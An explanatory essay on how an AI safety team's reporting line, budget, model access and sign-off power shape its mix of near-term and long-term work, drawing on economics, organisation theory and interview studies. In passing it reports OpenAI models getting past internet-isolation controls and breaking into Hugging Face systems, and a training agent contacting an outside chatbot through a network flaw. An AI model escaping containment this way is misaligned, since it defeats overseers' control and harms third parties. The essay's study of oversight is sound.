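# How a safety team's place in an AI company shapes what it works on

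## What do AI safety teams do, and where can they sit in a company?

An AI safety team is a group of researchers and engineers who study how their company's AI models could cause harm and try to make that harm less likely. Some teams build filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Others study how people could supervise future AI systems that are better than they are at the task being supervised. Companies have put safety teams under product managers, research directors and policy chiefs, or in units of their own, and have often moved them. It is an open question whether moving a team changes what it works on, particularly how it divides its effort between today's models and much stronger ones.

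### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Employees use the model in their own work before the company offers it to customers.

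OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the safety work at each stage. Between stages, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

During research, OpenAI staff mostly contain and monitor the model, because the company does not think it can yet rely on a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm. Training runs have no internet connection, and engineers set several of the company's strongest models to search for gaps in the isolation. These precautions follow an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a smaller lapse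 on 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network's address system. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would involve safety staff in decisions about training as well as release.

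Deploying a model internally increases the risk, since it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Before public release, they run more tests, bring in outside testers for the strongest models and publish the results. After release, investigators look for accounts that use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

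Other developers say they act at roughly the same points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the companies set out when or how often they run tests, typically during training, before release and after it. Nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

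### Five kinds of work

Near-term mitigation reduces harm from models that people use now or will use soon. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates measures that change the model itself from measures in the system around it. A classifier is one of the measures in the surrounding system. It is a separate program that reads the user's request and the model's reply, and blocks the exchange if it looks like help with a weapon.

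A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding required the company to add stronger safeguards. The people who run an evaluation measure the danger, and somebody else, often another team, works to reduce it.

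Long-term alignment research tries to ensure that future AI systems, much more capable than today's, pursue what their developers intend. One worry is that a system trained on results might learn a long plan that scores well for reasons its supervisors cannot understand. Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA to prevent this. It rewards each step based on a supervisor's judgement of whether the step looks wise, instead of the eventual outcome, so the system gains nothing from a scheme that would only benefit it later. The method is meant for when supervisors can no longer spot such schemes.

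Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. A typical project is a lie detector that uses the model's internal activity instead of its words. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, three researchers at Google DeepMind, have written that such detectors are hard even to test, because a fair test needs examples that everyone agrees are lies, and those are scarce for language models.

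A responsible AI team, often called an AI ethics team, works on fairness, bias, privacy and other harms to users and the public. It might check whether a model that sorts job applications scores women lower than equally qualified men. This work has its own history and literature, and the frontier safety policies mostly leave it out. Of the twelve that METR compared, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination among the risks they cover.

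One company may run most of these at once. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online survey of safety research, lists separate teams for mitigations (refusal training, account bans), risk assessment, interpretability, "amplified oversight" and loss of control.

### Five placements

A safety team's placement is whom it reports to and which division it belongs to. Two proposals for how AI companies should divide responsibility together cover most of the places where a safety team could go, though neither describes real companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model from banking and other industries, in which one group of managers runs the risky business, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that fall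 under the EU's AI Act, divides responsibility in a similar way.

- Under product. The team answers to an executive who ships and sells the models. Schuett would make the managers of individual AI products the first people responsible for the risks of those products.
- Under research. Here the team shares a chain of command with the people who train the next model. Schuett gives the first responsibility to research leads in smaller laboratories, where research is the main business. Google DeepMind's safety teams belong to a research laboratory that is itself a subsidiary of a larger company.
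- Under a corporate function, such as policy, legal or trust and safety (the department that writes and enforces rules for users). Schuett wanted risk managers and lawyers to do the challenging, and advised companies against giving that duty to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, who rarely think of risk management as their job.
- As a separate unit that reports to the chief executive. The European code comes close to this. It asks for at least one senior executive, for example a chief risk officer, to monitor how the company handles severe risks, and that executive must not also run research or product development.
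- Under the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for what they know. An internal audit team that reports straight to them gives them a second source. Schuett saw no public sign in 2022 that laboratories of the size of OpenAI or DeepMind had adopted the three-line model, and noted that such laboratories usually had no internal audit team at all.

An embedded team sits inside the division whose models or products it examines. An independent safety unit has a reporting line and budget outside that division. The same team can be independent of one division and embedded in another. For example, a group under the head of research may be well placed to criticise a product launch but badly placed to criticise a training run.

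Real companies do not always fit the list. In March 2026, Anthropic moved three research teams into an institute led by co-founder Jack Clark as "Head of Public Benefit", which is neither an ordinary research post nor an ordinary policy one. One of those teams is the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do. OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, belongs to a division called Safety Systems, but the job spans research, policy and product, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

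### What a box on the chart leaves out

When people say that a company has "moved safety under product", they may mean any of four changes, and these need not happen together.

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers who set its goals and budget and review its members' performance. It is the part of the team's place in the company that an organisation chart shows.

Control of budget and computing power means how freely the team can decide to spend what it has. A manager can grant a yearly sum and leave the team to spend it, or can approve every large experiment. Computing power is considered separately from money because even a well-paid team can't run experiments on large models without enough of it. The European Commission code lists staff, money, information and computing power as separate resources that companies should provide to the people responsible for risk.

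Access to models covers which versions a team can examine, how early, and how deeply. An interpretability researcher needs the model's internals, whereas someone who tests refusals can use the same chat window as a customer. Access does not depend on a reporting line. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards on site, although no OpenAI manager controls the assessors' careers. People inside a company can also lack access. Schuett passes on a warning from research on banks that people who monitor risk may not realise they see only what the business side chooses to show them.

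Sign-off authority is the formal power to approve, delay or block a model's training or release. It is easy to confuse with influence. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Safety staff had raised concerns before the release was stopped, but that doesn't show who had the power to stop it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group consists of leaders from several parts of the company, so it is not a team with its own place in the company's structure.

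Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness can propose changes to the framework, as can the advisory group, several other officers and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs.

A safety team's reporting line, computing power, access to models and authority over releases don't always go together. At Halden AI, an invented company, eight people test whether models can help with biological weapons. Their manager reports to the chief executive, so they look independent on the organization chart. But their computing power comes from the research division, whose head decides which jobs run first, and the head of product signs the release. They receive each model nine days before launch, after refusal training, so they cannot see what it would do without that training.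 An interpretability group at the same company reports to the head of research, which looks like a weaker position, yet it has a reserved share of the computing cluster and can open any version of the model on the day it is created. If the eight testers gave up a two-year study of how dangerous skills emerge during training and did quick pre-launch checks instead, the cause would be the nine-day window, which leaves time for little more than a checklist, and not their reporting line.

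### The question, and how to measure an answer

To isolate the effect of a safety team's placement, we would have to compare the same company at the same moment, with the same staff, money and models, but with the team placed differently. We could then see whether the team chose different projects and whether its effort shifted between near-term mitigation and long-term alignment research. Nobody can run that experiment. In practice, a company moves a team around the same time as it changes strategy, loses senior researchers or finds a new danger in its models, and any of these could also change the team's work. We therefore need to know which of the four parts of the team's position changed, and what else changed with them.

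The split between near-term and long-term work also depends on how one counts, because the two overlap a good deal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper in Shallow Review's list, addresses two everyday product problems. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model out of its refusals. But three of the paper's five authors are also listed on the lab's long-term plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They may have seen the paper as a product fix, a small trial of something they want for stronger systems, or both.

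The boundary between long-term research and immediate safety work also shifts over time. Models breaking out of their test environments used to be a subject for long-term research, but in July 2026 OpenAI's security staff had to respond to an actual case. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed alignment research as one of three ways to strengthen safeguards, along with securing its research environments and expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Someone who counted "alignment" projects at the company before and after that summer could conclude that long-term work had increased, even though part of the increase was a response to an immediate emergency.

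Team names are a poor guide for the same reason. Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team sounds as if it works only on long-term problems, but its remit includes alignment evaluations, which can serve as checks on a model that is about to ship. A better method is to ask of each project which model the work is for, whether a release is waiting on the result, and whether the method should keep working once models outperform the people who supervise them. Some projects will count as both near-term mitigation and long-term research. Training a model against flattery because users complained is near-term mitigation, whatever the team is called. If the team then spends a year finding out whether the same training works in far stronger models, that year counts as long-term research, even if the team reports to the head of product.

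## Why would a reporting line change what a team works on?

A new reporting line can change a safety team's work even if nobody orders the team to drop a project. The managers above the team decide how its performance is judged, which meetings it attends, how much computing power it gets and whom it hires. Economists and organisation theorists were studying how such decisions affect employees long before AI companies had safety teams. None of the works discussed here is about AI companies, so applying them to a safety team takes some inference, but the predictions are specific enough for evidence to disprove them.

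### How a reward for one task reduces effort on another

When an employee has several tasks, incentive pay affects how they divide their time as well as how hard they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the standard economic model of incentive pay, in which the employee had one task, to cover this case. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure.

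In the model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the burden of that effort depends on all the tasks together. The employer cannot see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays more when those measures improve. The employee adds effort to each task until the extra pay from a little more would only just make up for the extra burden.

Two tasks are enough to show what could happen to a safety team. Let a be the team's effort on near-term mitigation and b its effort on long-term alignment research. Let w1 and w2 be the rewards for each unit of a and b. These need not be money; for researchers they might be promotions, computing power or a vice-president's good opinion. The team's payoff is its rewards minus the cost of its effort:

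w1·a + w2·b − [½(a² + b²) + c·a·b]

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The number c, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If c is positive, work on one task makes the other more costly, perhaps because the same tired people do both. The team does best when each reward equals the cost of a little more effort on that task, so w1 = a + c·b and w2 = b + c·a. Solving the two equations gives

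b = (w2 − c·w1) / (1 − c²)

and a has the same formula with w1 and w2 swapped.

| c | Reward for mitigation (w1) | Reward for research (w2) | Effort on mitigation (a) | Effort on research (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With c at 0.5 and equal rewards, the team splits its effort evenly. If the reward for mitigation rises to 1.5, effort on mitigation doubles and effort on research halves, although the reward for research has not changed. At 2, research stops. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real company.

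A head of product could shift a safety team away from long-term research without disliking that research. She sees the number of successful jailbreaks fall from month to month and praises the people who reduced it, but she has no similar figure showing whether a method for supervising superhuman systems improved this quarter.

She could restore the research effort by raising its reward to 1.25, as in the fourth row, but only if she can measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an employer can't measure a task, the only way to encourage it through performance pay is to reward the measurable task less. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder, and a bonus for finishing on time would draw the builder away from careful work that the homeowner can't easily check. The result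 assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which seems true of researchers who joined a company to work on alignment.

An employer can also split the tasks between people. In a version of the model with two identical employees and many small tasks, the employer does best by giving one employee all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. An AI company following this advice would have one team for mitigations and another for long-term research. Both teams could sit inside the product division, as long as the long-term researchers' manager did not judge them by the mitigation team's numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerated how freely an employer can separate tasks, and safety work, such as training an AI model against flattery, is often hard to separate.

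The last two rows of the table give the best case for mixing the two kinds of work. When c is negative, each task makes the other easier, so a higher reward for mitigation also increases research. For example, someone who spends the morning on real jailbreaks may find it easier that afternoon to design a training method that withstands them. This effect requires that work on one task reduce the effort the same people need for the other. A benefit to the company from having both isn't enough, because the team's choices depend on its own effort and rewards.

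The model therefore predicts that a team moved under product will do less long-term research if its managers start to reward mitigation more, the same people do both kinds of work, and the two compete for their time. The prediction would fail if research held steady after such a change in rewards. If research fell while performance reviews and promotion rules stayed the same, that would suggest another cause. Staff in an independent safety unit have the same reason to neglect long-term work as staff under a head of product if they win promotion by clearing launches quickly.

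### What a team hears about

Managers can also influence a team without changing its rewards. Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that people in organisations can attend to only a few things at once, and that the structure around them affects which ones. Building on this, Ocasio (1997) argued in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that people act on the problems and solutions that have their attention, which depends on their situation. A company's rules, division of jobs, meetings and reports put different people in different situations.

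To support the claim about situations, Ocasio describes field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where a single piece of litter lay on the ground. Littering also fell when people watched somebody else drop litter in a clean place, so they were not simply copying. Cialdini thought the lone piece of litter reminded people of the rule against littering. These experiments are good evidence that surroundings can steer a decision that takes seconds, but much weaker evidence about research programmes that last for years.

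The article's corporate evidence is more relevant here but less rigorous. Ocasio reinterprets Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions at a large American company, where managers at different levels defined the situation differently and paid attention to different issues. A company may focus on long-term competitive threats when it writes a strategic plan and on short-term cash flow when it approves investments, even if some of the same executives take part in both. Production problems are more prominent in a meeting at a factory than in one at headquarters.

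A safety team under product would probably sit in launch reviews, read user complaints and plan around release dates. An interpretability researcher who hears about jailbreaks every week may start to think of projects about them, even if her pay doesn't depend on them. Under research, she would hear more about training runs and what the next model might be able to do. That could draw her towards problems expected in the next generation of models, rather than in systems much stronger than today's. So the attention-based view does not imply that a team under research will focus on the long term. An independent unit may be less tied to release dates but also miss early signs of trouble that an embedded team would hear about in casual conversation.

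If attention is the main mechanism, a team's projects should depend on the information that reaches it, regardless of its place in the organisation chart. A company could test this by giving a safety team that reports to research a seat in the weekly launch review while leaving its manager, budget and promotion rules alone. If the team took on more near-term projects over the next few months, that would support the theory, and no change would count against it. It would also count against the theory if a team that moved under product changed its agenda despite keeping all its old meetings and documents.

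Outside events make such a test difficult. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, people throughout the company had a reason to think about containment. Individuals also make it difficult. Ocasio distinguishes a position from the person in it and allows senior managers some freedom to direct attention according to their own beliefs, so a product executive who cares about long-term alignment could keep it on the agenda.

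Ocasio's account is also weak as a source of predictions, because it could fit almost any change in a team's agenda after the fact. He describes it as an initial formulation with very general mechanisms, and presents it as able to explain both why companies adapt and why they fail to. The theory has since become influential in strategy research, as Joseph and colleagues (2024) note, but to test it, a researcher has to write down beforehand which meetings and reports should matter.

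### Who decides, and who knows enough to decide

An organisation chart shows who has the right to make a decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called this right formal authority and distinguished it from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. The difference comes from information. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows far more and their aims are similar enough, the boss does better to approve what the subordinate proposes.

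In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose values neither knows at first. The boss learns the values with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss has learned them, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate has, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it benefits her on average, while picking a project blindly could be disastrous. If neither has, they do nothing. So even though the boss has the full right to decide, her real authority depends on E.

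Suppose that Halden AI, the invented company whose eight testers see each release nine days before launch, gave those testers a veto, and so formal control over every release. In the model, the testers would be the boss and the product division the subordinate. If nine days give the testers a 20 per cent chance of understanding a release well enough to judge it, and the product division has a 90 per cent chance, the testers' own judgement settles 20 per cent of releases. In another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), they approve what the product division wants. Nothing ships in the remaining 8 per cent.

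A safety unit that is in doubt about a launch should arguably refuse to approve it. In the basic model, an uninformed boss approves her subordinate's project because she usually gains something from it, whereas a safety unit gains little from a launch and takes much of the blame if it goes badly. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote, where one of the plausible projects would actually harm the boss. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules that project out. She needs to know only enough to check the evidence, which is less than she would need to find the danger herself.

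The safety documentation that OpenAI has proposed requiring before training runs could work this way, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The main difficulty is verifying the evidence, since a reviewer who has to trust the developer's interpretation is again approving in ignorance. The model also leaves out the political risk that executives who see a unit refuse launch after launch for lack of evidence will take away its veto.

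The timing of a veto also matters. In one extension of the model, the subordinate can start a project without permission, and the boss can stop it later at some loss. She does so only when letting it continue would be worse. A safety unit that first sees an AI model after the company has booked the launch event is in the same position, and will probably use its veto only for the worst problems.

Holding a veto can even make it harder to get information. If a subordinate helps his boss understand the options, she becomes more likely to choose her own favourite, which gives him only a fraction β of what his own favourite would. If he says nothing and she stays uninformed, he has a probability e of finding his favourite and getting it approved. So he gains by telling her only if β is greater than e. For example, a product team that expects to get 40 per cent of what it wants from a well-informed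 safety unit, and is 90 per cent likely to work out its own preferred plan, does better to keep quiet. If the product team had the final decision, it could talk freely, because advisers might improve the plan but could not overrule it. This is a serious argument for embedding safety staff as advisers, although being fully informed without the power to block anything has obvious problems too.

The same reasoning applies to a safety team's choice of research, with the team as the subordinate. A team has more reason to investigate its own ideas when its boss is unlikely to overrule them. If, for example, the benefit to the team of getting its favourite project is 1 and the cost of investigating with effort e is ½e², the team chooses e = 1 − E, where E is the chance that the executive knows enough to choose for herself. When E is 20 per cent, the team's effort is 0.8 and it sets the agenda 64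 per cent of the time. When E is 60 per cent, its effort falls to 0.4 and it sets the agenda 16 per cent of the time, although nobody's formal rights have changed.

A busy head of product who can't follow alignment research might therefore give a team more freedom than a research director who used to do that research. The team may not be better off, though, because the research director is more likely to want the projects the team wants.

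This account predicts that a unit with a formal veto but late or shallow access will mostly approve what the product division proposes, and that earlier access will increase its influence even if its powers stay the same. It would be evidence against the account if a unit with late or shallow access regularly found its own grounds for changing releases. The account also predicts that a new boss will change a team's research agenda little until the boss knows enough to disagree with it. A team that dropped its long-term projects within weeks of moving under an executive who had no time to look at them would be a counterexample, unless the team was anticipating what she was likely to reward.

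### Central laboratories and divisional ones

These theories explain how a reporting line could matter, but not whether it does. The closest large body of evidence comes from ordinary companies with several divisions. In some, headquarters funds research and laboratory directors report to corporate management, while in others the laboratories report to the divisions that sell the products.

Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared the patents of companies with these two structures. They judged an invention's importance by how later patents cited it, and measured centralisation partly by who controlled the research budget. Companies with centralised research produced inventions with a larger and broader influence on later technology. They explained this by saying that a central laboratory makes it easier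 to coordinate work across divisions and to search for ideas far from the company's existing products. Another, simpler explanation is that researchers tend to work on what helps the part of the company that funds and promotes them, which may be one product line or the whole firm.

The 2004 study compared companies but did not follow them as they reorganised. Argyres, Rios and Silverman later studied changes over time in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (2019). They used an annual survey of more than 130 large corporations, run by a trade association, the Industrial Research Institute, from 1991 to 2000, and kept 96 of the corporations. They measured centralisation by the share of each research budget that came from headquarters instead of business units. They used patents to trace which inventors had worked together, how widely inventors searched for ideas and how broadly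 later inventors used the results.

When headquarters took over more of the budget, researchers who had never patented together began to do so. As these networks grew, researchers searched more broadly and their inventions had broader influence. The new collaborations accounted for only about 13 to 18 per cent of the link between budgets and inventions, so rewards, attention or something else could explain the rest. Moving budgets out to the business units seemed to have little effect on collaboration or inventions, though Argyres and colleagues had expected it to narrow both. Perhaps people who have learned to work together keep doing so after the money moves.

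A larger study points in a similar direction. In *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011) examined 1,290 listed companies, 2,615 of their affiliates and 594,903 patents, partly by looking at which unit of a company held each patent. They treated the choice of structure as a trade-off between responding to a division's immediate needs and doing research that could help the whole firm. In the version published in 2014, companies with centralised research spent more on research, published more scientific papers and obtained more patents per dollar of research spending.

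It's hard to tell cause from effect in any of these studies. A company that has decided to invest in fundamental science may centralise its laboratories as part of that plan, in which case the reporting line is a result of the strategy. Argyres and colleagues say they could not establish causation.

The analogy with AI safety is also rough. A patent can have broad influence without concerning the distant future, so breadth is a poor stand-in for long-term alignment research. Near-term mitigation often resembles product development more than research, and Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022), in *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation*, point out that earlier studies looked almost entirely at research. Central funding also doesn't guarantee independence, because an AI company's central research division may be the group that trains the models.

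A cautious prediction is that safety teams with company-wide funding will produce methods that work across many models and products, while teams with product funding will produce more fixes for one product. The second study also suggests that moving a team to the centre should gradually widen its work, while moving it into a product division may change little, at least at first. Evidence against the prediction would include product-funded teams whose methods spread just as widely, or centrally funded teams whose work was already broad before they got that funding.

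### Who joins and who leaves

A reporting line can change a team's work by changing who gets hired. Aghion and Tirole mostly take as given how closely a boss's and a subordinate's goals match, but they note that an employer can change this through recruitment and training. A head of product with two vacancies on a safety team may hire engineers who have shipped moderation systems, while a head of research might hire people who have published on supervising stronger models. Either manager would get a team that wanted to do roughly what the manager wanted, without having to offer special rewards.

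Giving employees authority also helps a company attract them. In the same model, an employer can offer control over decisions as a substitute for pay, and it should give away the decisions that matter a lot to the employee and little to itself. The choice of research topic looks like such a decision, especially for a scientist who could work at a university. But it matters more to the company when every large experiment takes computing power from a training run. If the company then takes back control over topics, it has to pay more or accept that some researchers will leave.

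Suppose a team has ten members. Five spend 80 per cent of their time on long-term research and five spend 20 per cent, so the team's average is 50 per cent. After the team moves under product, three of the first group resign and their manager replaces them with people who spend 20 per cent. The average falls to 32 per cent, although nobody who stayed has changed how they work.

If a team's projects changed because of hiring and departures, counting them before and after the new reporting line would make it look as if the new manager had redirected the researchers. Following individual researchers would help distinguish the two explanations. If hiring and departures explain most of the shift, people who stay should keep their old interests, and the new mix of projects should come from newcomers. If the people who stayed changed direction as much as the team did, hiring and departures would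 be a poor explanation.

The order of events can mislead too. Researchers may resign because they have heard about a move that the company has not yet announced. In other cases, a senior researcher leaves for unrelated reasons, and the company moves the remaining team because the team has lost its leader. Researchers who leave may also continue the same long-term research elsewhere, so the field doesn't lose it even though the company does.

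### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Rewards, attention and hiring can all push a safety team that reports to product towards near-term work, so we can't tell which of them caused a shift from its direction alone. The timing of the shift and the people involved are more informative. The timings here are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | What sets off the change | When it should appear | Whose work changes |
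|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | New standards for reviews, promotions or computing power | Around the first review under the new standards, or earlier if staff expect them | Existing staff, especially those who do both kinds of work |
| Attention | New meetings, reports and deadlines | Within weeks or a few months | Existing staff, even if their rewards stay the same |
| Real authority | A manager who knows enough to overrule the team | When the manager learns the field or hires somebody who knows it | The whole team, starting with projects it proposed itself |
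| Central or divisional funding | A change in who pays for the research | Gradually, and mainly when funding moves to the centre | Researchers who find new collaborators |
| Hiring and departures | Resignations, or a manager who recruits differently | At once for resignations, over a year or more for recruitment | The team's average, through newcomers and leavers |

A reorganisation usually changes several of these things at once, so the most useful cases are partial changes, such as a team that changes managers but keeps its budget and promotion committee, or one that gets early access to models without moving within the company.

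Interviews and publication counts miss different things. Interviews with ethics staff can show which rewards and meetings they thought mattered, but staff may not notice what they no longer hear about. Publication counts can track named researchers through a move, but they miss most product fixes, which companies seldom write up as papers. If a team did the same work as before but lost permission to publish half of it, a publication count would make it look as if the team had dropped half its research.

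## What do teams work on when product groups hold the power?

The most detailed evidence of how product pressure affects a safety team comes from responsible AI teams, also called ethics teams. By July 2023, two groups of researchers had interviewed dozens of people who worked on AI ethics, and journalists have reported what happened to such teams at Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft. Most of this evidence predates 2024, and very little of it concerns alignment research. But ethics teams faced a similar choice between small fixes that a product needed soon and larger problems whose solution might take years or hurt the product.

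### Two sets of interviews

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. All worked on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers, and several had lost their jobs in layoffs. The researchers asked what the interviewees did day to day and whether that work changed the products.

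*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four interviewees worked on machine learning but not on ethics, and gave an outside view of the ethics teams. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on their legal department's advice, so the sample may miss some of the most serious disputes.

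Neither study compared embedded teams with independent ones, so neither can show what the same people would have done under a different manager. Ahlawat and colleagues also left out researchers who never worked with product teams, so their interviewees were bound to talk mostly about products. The interviews are more useful for showing which problems these people managed to work on and which they had to give up. They took place before companies published the frontier safety policies that METR later compared.

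### Which problems get attention

One applied scientist worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release process, but recalled being told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." With so little authority, ethics staff had to persuade product teams to make changes, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that the staff relied on three arguments.

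| Argument | Work it helped | Work it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| The company could break a law or face a lawsuit | Documentation of models; fairness in the delivery of adverts | Explaining models' decisions; giving users more control |
| The product will work better | Fewer false or abusive replies from language models; equally good service for different users | Harms to small groups or in little-used features |
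| There is a public crisis | Rapid fixes during elections and unrest | Known flaws that had not yet made the news |

Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. A product manager who worked on fairness told them that when a problem carries no legal risk in the near future and is costly for the product to fix, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team objected that such a small share of content would not help it meet its main targets.

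Ethics staff narrowed their proposals in advance because they expected product teams to resist, so often nobody had to turn a project down. Some also worried about how their own performance would look if a project helped only a few users. This is roughly what the multitask model of incentives predicts.

A choice similar to the one between near-term and long-term safety work also came up in the interviews. Product teams planned in cycles of two weeks to three months, while ethics staff wanted to prepare for problems much further ahead. Long projects kept losing priority unless they became part of the product team's formal goals. One engineer noticed that most product teams thought about ethics at the very end of development, so the engineer focused on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending slower ones, such as collecting new data. One company introduced a list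 of blocked terms so hastily before public demonstrations of its new products that the list broke other systems. For a frontier safety team, the equivalent might be an output filter that engineers add in launch week while work on the model's underlying behaviour waits.

Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike a measurement, a fix might stop a product team from doing what it had planned. One team got its fairness metric into the system its company uses to test product changes, but getting people to act on the metric was a separate struggle. If frontier safety teams meet similar resistance from product groups, they could shift towards evaluations and away from changes to the model.

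Ethics staff also struggled to justify their work against company targets. One intern, whom Ali and colleagues call James, worked at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to restrain some of the company's AI products, but had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. James never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. When another interviewee recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 per cent, a question that often has no clear answer. Ali and colleagues worried that ethics staff were spending time trying to measure what might not be measurable instead of introducing practices likely to help.

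A team outside the product groups might still face these limits. One of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. The product teams that let ethics staff in often had members with a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. Such an ethics team may formally be free to choose its questions, but in practice it works on the products whose teams let it in.

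### Three bosses in three months

Several interviewees told Ali and colleagues that frequent reorganisations made their work harder. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned, though knowing this might have kept him from repeating their projects. He thought technology companies experiment with their organisation charts much as they do with their websites, keeping any change that seems to improve their metrics.

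Reorganisations were stressful for product teams too, but ethics staff had more to lose because they had little formal authority and relied on knowing whom to talk to. An interviewee called Dave would find out who had the most influence in a product team and who needed to be in the room when he presented his results. After a reorganisation, someone in Dave's position has to learn all this again. Dave eventually left a company where he had set up the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to raise the alarm about launches without any protection.

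A reorganisation may therefore push a team towards short projects wherever the team moves. A two-year study is hard to finish if the product team that supplies the data gets a new manager every few months. Insecurity has a similar effect. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff who needed to build support for their team looked for widely used products, easy fixes and crises, where they could show results quickly. So if a team drops a long project after it moves under product, the upheaval may be as much the cause as the new management. Comparing the team with others that moved elsewhere would help to separate the two causes.

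### The case for working close to product

Many of the same interviewees wanted more contact with product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams inside product or engineering divisions could learn what product teams were planning and set their quarterly goals around the upcoming products that looked riskiest. A team outside those divisions may hear about a launch too late. One product manager said that other teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another interviewee's team had to write its own software to collect a product's outputs because the product group had not given it suitable access.

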